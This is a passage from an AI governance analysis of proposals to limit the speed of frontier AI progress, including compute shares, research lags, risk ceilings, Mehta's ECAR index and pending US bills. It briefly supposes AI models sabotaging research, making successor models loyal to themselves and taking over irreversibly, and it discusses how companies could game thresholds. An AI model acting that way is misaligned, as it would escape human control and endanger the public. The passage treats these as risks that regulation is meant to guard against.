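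To model the effect, the group assumed that the shares take effect once AI has fully automated software engineering, and that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, for a total of 10%. Redwood's formula gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If capability research had previously used half of a company's compute, the compute for that research would fall fivefold. With people still doing the work, the research pace would fall to 0.2^0.45, or 48% of what it was. If AI agents did the work on the same computers, labor would also fall fivefold, and the pace would fall to 20%.

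In the group's model, most of the time gained comes at relatively low capability levels. As a simplified example, suppose four stages of progress would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months at full speed. Slowing each one fivefold makes them last 40, 20, 10 and 5 months. Of the 60 extra months, 32 fall in the first stage and only four in the last, which is the most dangerous. To make the last stage take a year, the regulator would have to cut the research share from 10% to about 4% by then.

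### A lag on the models that do research

In the group's model, the nine-month lag allows faster progress than the compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, because a fixed delay puts researchers further behind when models improve quickly. At Anthropic's old pace of 13.6 points a year, researchers would work with models about 10 points behind the newest, and at twice that pace, about 20 points behind. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, without anyone having to measure the speed. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate also have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little.

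It would also delay the moment when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own goals. And companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give everyone else more time to adapt.

A company could evade the lag by describing research as something else, such as ordinary software maintenance. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do. Exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring would be valuable, but companies could falsely claim them for other work. If that became a serious problem, the group would drop the exceptions. The end date of training also needs a strict definition. Otherwise a company could register an early version of a model, wait nine months, and present everything added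 since then as a minor update.

### Pace as a stand-in for risk

AI Futures Project calls the pace of progress an imperfect proxy for avoiding catastrophe. If a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, slowing down would probably help, but the company should above all withdraw that model until it understands the problem. A rule about pace gives the company no particular reason to do so, and only by accident rewards it for choosing a design that is ten times less efficient but much safer.

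The fourth option therefore limits risk directly. Several independent groups, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to disaster. The government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster.

The group's example shows how much risk such a rule might still permit. It supposes that an unrestricted transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI taking over irreversibly. Regulation might bring that down to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three companies, this works out at roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic holds if the risks are independent and the transition still takes 18 months:

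1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

But the rule is meant to slow the transition. If the transition took 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would permit a total risk of 60%. The ceiling would have to fall as the transition got longer, or the assessors would have to limit the total risk.

Companies would try to game a risk ceiling by pressing the assessors to accept optimistic estimates, and nobody could prove afterward that a judgment had been biased. Using several assessors, with the same weights for every company, reduces the influence of any one of them, but it doesn't help if they all depend on the companies for access or if a government uses the process to punish a company it dislikes. The group admits that compute shares are harder to abuse in this way, because they apply equally to everyone and an auditor can count processors. A risk ceiling also does little to encourage safety research whose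 benefits are years away.

The choice is partly between a measure that tracks danger poorly and one that people can easily manipulate. AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling if a government can run it competently, but proposes starting with simpler rules because good assessors and methods take time to develop.

### When to start

The US can't slow down indefinitely by itself. The group estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if US development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A long pause now could use up lead time that would be more useful later.

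Waiting is also risky, because a government that plans to act only when AI has automated coding may change its mind, or may not agree that this has happened until AI has passed more dangerous milestones. Weak security also reduces the value of a company's lead, since others may steal its model.

The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI automates coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing today, but all of them favor trying a moderate version now. Their first choice is to reserve 5–20% of compute for published safety research, so that companies and auditors can work out the publication rules.

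## Speed triggers in public oversight and law

A government could also limit the growth of capability itself. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an essay by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, contains an early version of this idea. They argued that the leading developers would need to coordinate. They suggested that governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or that everyone could agree that the growth of capability at the frontier should be "limited to a certain rate per year".

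A new body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would support the agreement. It would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, while smaller projects would not need licenses or audits. The founders did not specify the yearly rate or how to measure it, though they hoped that tracking compute and energy use would help make oversight practical.

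Another OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, had suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but limiting it doesn't restrict improvements in algorithms. If a rule held compute to the threefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration while algorithmic progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year (3 × 9) instead of the usual ninefold (3 × 3).

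A limit on capability would cover both, but the regulator would have to choose a period over which to measure growth. Suppose the limit is 14 index points a year and a company finishes a model every three months. Each model could gain 3.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score on Anthropic's index. A year's allowance is large enough to measure, but the company could use all 14 points in one month and exceed the 10.5-point safety buffer from the earlier example. A yearly limit would therefore need a separate jump rule for individual models.

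### Mehta's measure of risk

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, sets out a much more detailed system for the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable and less regulated than their public models. In bank regulation, "macro-prudential" rules address risk building up across a whole industry. Under Mehta's system, a government coordinator collects reports from the leading developers and tightens their safety requirements when the industry as a whole speeds up.

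The main measure is effective compute-at-risk, or ECAR, which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, where 1 is the most widely deployed model. A sealed-off model would score zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for R once a model passes a capability threshold. The coordinator recalculates ECAR whenever a model's reach changes.

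Mehta's hypothetical example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It can use many tools but can't deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a pipeline that feeds production systems, so R is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimate of ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. The coordinator uses the upper end of both ranges, which gives 6.4 × 10^25. That puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

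Using the upper end means that a company that discloses less faces stricter requirements, because its ranges are wider. Mehta attributes the agent's tier to incomplete disclosure about its tools. However, full disclosure about tools might not have lowered the tier. With A settled at 0.70 and R still at 0.25, ECAR would be 5.25 × 10^25, just inside the strictest tier.

Two further measures adjust the requirements for each model. One counts hours of adversarial testing, giving less weight to testers who work for the developer or have limited access. With this weighting, the agent's 1,680 hours count as 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The other measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent's score of 0.62 is below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an audit,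 give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation. All these thresholds are illustrative.

### The Capability Surge Index

The Capability Surge Index is the part of the system that tracks speed. Its main input is the recent rate of change in the total ECAR of frontier models across all developers that the coordinator has designated as systemically important. Mehta would match the measuring period to the doubling time of AI capability, which he puts at anywhere from weeks to a few quarters.

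Two faster inputs supplement it: whether models have crossed danger thresholds declared in advance, and how quickly scores are rising on standard tests of autonomous tasks.

The following example uses invented numbers for three developers, with compute and ECAR in units of 10^25 operations.

| Developer | C in January | C in July | A | R | ECAR in January | ECAR in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
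| North | 20 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 10 | 20 |
| East | 20 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 | 6 |
| South | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | | | | 20 | 32 |

Total ECAR grew by 60% in six months. If it had been growing by 30% every six months before that, the coordinator would have good reason to call this a surge. The coordinator could then raise the minimum for weighted testing from 1,000 hours to 1,500 for all three developers, including South, whose own figure did not change.

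Under what Mehta calls guided discretion, the coordinator would have to respond to the index in public but would make the final decision itself, as bank regulators do with the credit-to-GDP gap. He doesn't set a threshold for when growth counts as a surge or a formula for combining the three inputs, so the coordinator would have a lot of discretion.

The system also has a level trigger for dangers that appear before the index moves. If East's model crossed a declared threshold for cyberattacks in March, the coordinator could tighten controls at once instead of waiting for the July total. Mehta calls this a hybrid, in which recent trends set the basic requirements and crossing a threshold can override them.

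ECAR is hard to use for measuring speed because A and R are relative to the current leader. Suppose nobody's compute changes but North's model becomes twice as autonomous. North's A stays at 1.0, because it was already the leader, while East's falls to 0.4 and South's to 0.3. Total ECAR drops from 20 to 15, even though one model became more autonomous and nothing else changed. If the coordinator kept January's scale, North's A would become 2.0 and the total would rise to 30. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. That may be reasonable for comparing models at one moment, but a growth rate needs a fixed scale. The test slopes might still reveal the change if the coordinator gave them enough weight.

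### Gaming a moving threshold

Mehta argues that companies can game a fixed threshold by staying just below it, and that a moving one is harder to plan releases around. He cites bank regulators' experience but has no experiments on AI developers.

The argument is partly right, because a company can calculate its own ECAR but doesn't know what its competitors will report, so it can't be sure where a threshold based on the industry total will be. This protection is weaker when one company dominates the total. In the example, North accounts for 10 of the 12 units of growth. If it postponed half of its extra compute until after the July reading, the total would be 27 and growth would be 35%. If the coordinator usually acted at 40%, North could avoid tighter rules by timing its training runs.

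A growth rate can also look lower if the starting figure is too high. If the three developers overstated their January figures by a quarter, the reported total would rise from 25 to 32, an apparent growth of 28%. The drawback for developers is that a higher ECAR brings stricter controls on each model in the meantime.

Gradual requirements probably discourage gaming more than moving ones. With a sharp boundary at 5 × 10^25, a company can avoid the strictest tier entirely by trimming its ECAR from 5.1 to 4.9 × 10^25. If the required testing instead rises in proportion to ECAR, the same trim reduces the testing by only 4%, even if the scale never moves. Mehta also recommends gradual increases, though his worked example uses tiers.

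Mehta considers manipulation of the inputs the most serious structural weakness of his system. Banks have lowered their capital requirements by choosing favorable assumptions in their own risk models, so regulators no longer let those models bring a bank's risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta proposes similar protections for AI, including standard tables for assigning A and R, publication of both the company's figure and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for false reports.

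He also concedes several limits to the comparison with banking. The index can't distinguish a real acceleration from companies racing or copying one another's ideas. Auditors can check whether a bank's balance sheet adds up, but they have no equivalent check for AI capability. Markets don't continually reprice the risk of an AI developer, and regulators have less time to think because AI changes within weeks or quarters. If bank safeguards fail, a central bank can lend money in an emergency, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a misaligned system that has spread. The proposal also assumes that major developers comply.

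Mehta acknowledges that such a system could therefore give false assurance. He proposes treating the measures as estimates and using pilot exercises to test and correct them. Until those exercises take place, the index is better suited to starting an investigation than to imposing controls automatically.

### Bills in Congress

Reps. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Their announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presents the bill as a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by AI company employees. It argues that the government has no reliable way to track how fast companies' internal capabilities are accelerating or when they suddenly jump.

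The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, to track trends in AI's ability to develop new AI. Evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures, such as estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and for the methods behind those figures. Federal tests before deployment would also have to measure how well a model can do AI research by itself.

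These figures would help show a trend, but they wouldn't establish how much of a speed-up AI had caused. The bill also doesn't set a speed at which anyone must act.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) goes much further. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, and said they were still seeking comments. Targeted News Service carried the start of Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December.

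In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the draft the first bill to deal directly with pacing. It would let CAISI make companies "specify" and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or accept similar bounds on the inputs to development. These two options would cover both of OpenAI's early ideas. CAISI could also require a stated level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

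CAISI would decide whether to impose a bound, though the word "specify" suggests that a company might propose the figure. The quoted clause does not include a rate, scale or measuring period. This gives the regulator a lot of discretion, but a number fixed in law could quickly become useless as benchmarks saturate and developers recalculate their indexes.

The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but neither directly addresses the pace of development. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model's release. The FRONTIER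 Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If that delay covers the growth bounds and the bill became law in January 2027, the bounds could not apply before July 2028. In 18 months, Anthropic's index would rise about 20 points at the company's old pace, close to the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. At twice that pace, it would rise about 41 points.

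### Asking companies to agree

On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers who were lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) want the companies to negotiate the framework together and let third parties verify that they comply. They present it as an addition to government action, which they expect to move more slowly than AI.

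The statement gives no speed limit, but it suggests that the companies could stop coordinating only once alignment and safety were advancing faster than capabilities. As with the gap between capability and control in the first section, safety could still be far behind at that point. If it were 30 points behind on some common scale and improved two points a year faster than capability, it would take 15 years to catch up. A workable framework would also need a limit on the gap.

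Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up. His second essay, in November, listed five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people. The limit is a waiting period before a new model can help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law.

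The effect of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research than the previous one, because staff can still use the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the company loses about 2.3 days of progress in a 14-day wait and 15 days in a 90-day wait. If it would double the pace, the losses are 7 and 45 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Even on what he considers the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, the waits would total only 84 days and delay progress by less than that. The experiment could still be useful as a test of whether a company can keep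 powerful models out of its own research.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What is measured | Clock | Value | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's growth limit, 2023 | Capability at the frontier | Calendar year | "A certain rate" | Parties to an agreement, backed by an international body | Growth stays within the limit |
| Mehta's Capability Surge Index, July 2026 | Total ECAR, danger thresholds crossed and slopes on autonomous tasks | Weeks to a few quarters | None set | Government coordinator | A public decision on whether to tighten controls |
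| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development | Not set in the quoted clause | Not set in the quoted clause | CAISI | Companies must keep within the bounds |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, 2026 | AI's ability to do AI research, and work without human review | Trend over calendar time | None | CAISI | Tracking and testing |
| State lawmakers' framework, September 2026 | Progress on safety compared with capability | Not set | Safety must progress faster | Developers, with outside verification | Coordinated pacing |
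| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | Days since training ended | 14 adopted by Anthropic, 60–90 proposed for law | Anthropic now, lawmakers later | The new model may not help improve future ones |

OpenAI's limit is structured as a true rate trigger but doesn't specify a number. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator create a rate trigger. Mehta's index measures a rate, but the coordinator doesn't have to act at any particular reading, so the index is closer to an official warning signal. The state lawmakers compare two speeds without defining either. The Monitoring Act provides only for collecting information. Amodei's waiting period starts whenever a model advances the frontier by any amount.

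None of these proposals is in force as a public rule. The rate triggers already in use are the ones developers wrote for themselves.

### Competition

The main objection to a national speed limit is that other countries could overtake the one that adopts it. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to imitate and less to steal.

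How much time a growth limit provides depends on how closely Chinese progress follows American progress. Suppose both countries gain 27 points a year and the US leads by six months, or about 13.5 points. If a law halved American growth and China kept its pace, the lead would disappear in a year. If China also slowed, to 20 points a year, the lead would last about two years. A growth limit therefore needs a review date, or an international agreement like the one OpenAI imagined in 2023.

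Speed limits can also affect domestic competition. A company that copies known methods may improve faster than the leader while remaining far behind it. Under a limit of 14 points a year, a company that rose from 100 to 120 would break the rule, while a leader that rose from 130 to 140 would comply. OpenAI's wording avoids this by limiting growth "at the frontier". A regulator could do the same by applying the limit only to models that exceed the best score at the start of the year.

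Mehta raises the related concern that only large companies may be able to afford compliance. He would reserve the strictest requirements for the most important developers, offer startups supervised exemptions, and fund grants and free compliance tools. These measures should help small companies, but they wouldn't protect a large challenger just behind the leaders.

### State power

A regulator with access to every leading developer's internal models could misuse that access. Mehta warns that officials might spy on companies' capabilities, force them to help intelligence agencies, demand hidden access to their models, or punish companies out of political favor. A later government could also take over a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily.

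His safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, court review, and automatic expiry unless lawmakers renew the system. He accepts that these would reduce the danger without removing it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act likewise promise due process and describe its emergency powers as targeted. A growth bound would need particular care because a regulator that could set a different speed for each company could decide which one leads. A published bound that applied equally to every frontier developer would be harder to abuse.

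Mehta also wants the reports to exclude model weights and commercially sensitive details. That protects companies but makes speed harder to verify. When METR assessed Anthropic's pace, Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress for commercial reasons, and effective compute can't be calculated without them. Evaluators working inside a company could see these estimates without publishing them. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, so companies may soon have hired some of the people who could do this work.

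### Missing measurements

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, for compressing years of work into single sentences. It argues that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not exist yet, and that there are not enough certified assessors. Its greatest concern is that the draft would have displaced state AI laws, possibly before any federal system was ready to replace them.

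The SAFE AI Act mostly avoids that danger because states could keep stronger laws, but CAISI would still need a way to measure growth. Mehta replies to such objections that a reporting system would make the measurements possible. Banks spent decades reporting data before regulators could measure how the banks' risks were connected. The Monitoring Act would likewise collect figures before anyone had to set a limit.

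The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay could serve the same purpose if CAISI began collecting data immediately. If each developer produced one frontier model every three months, CAISI would have data on six models from each by the end of the delay. Anthropic's experience suggests that six models could reveal a large acceleration but would not give a precise rate. CAISI could start by limiting the growth of compute, which is easier to measure than capability, and use the capability data to check how much progress was coming from better algorithms.
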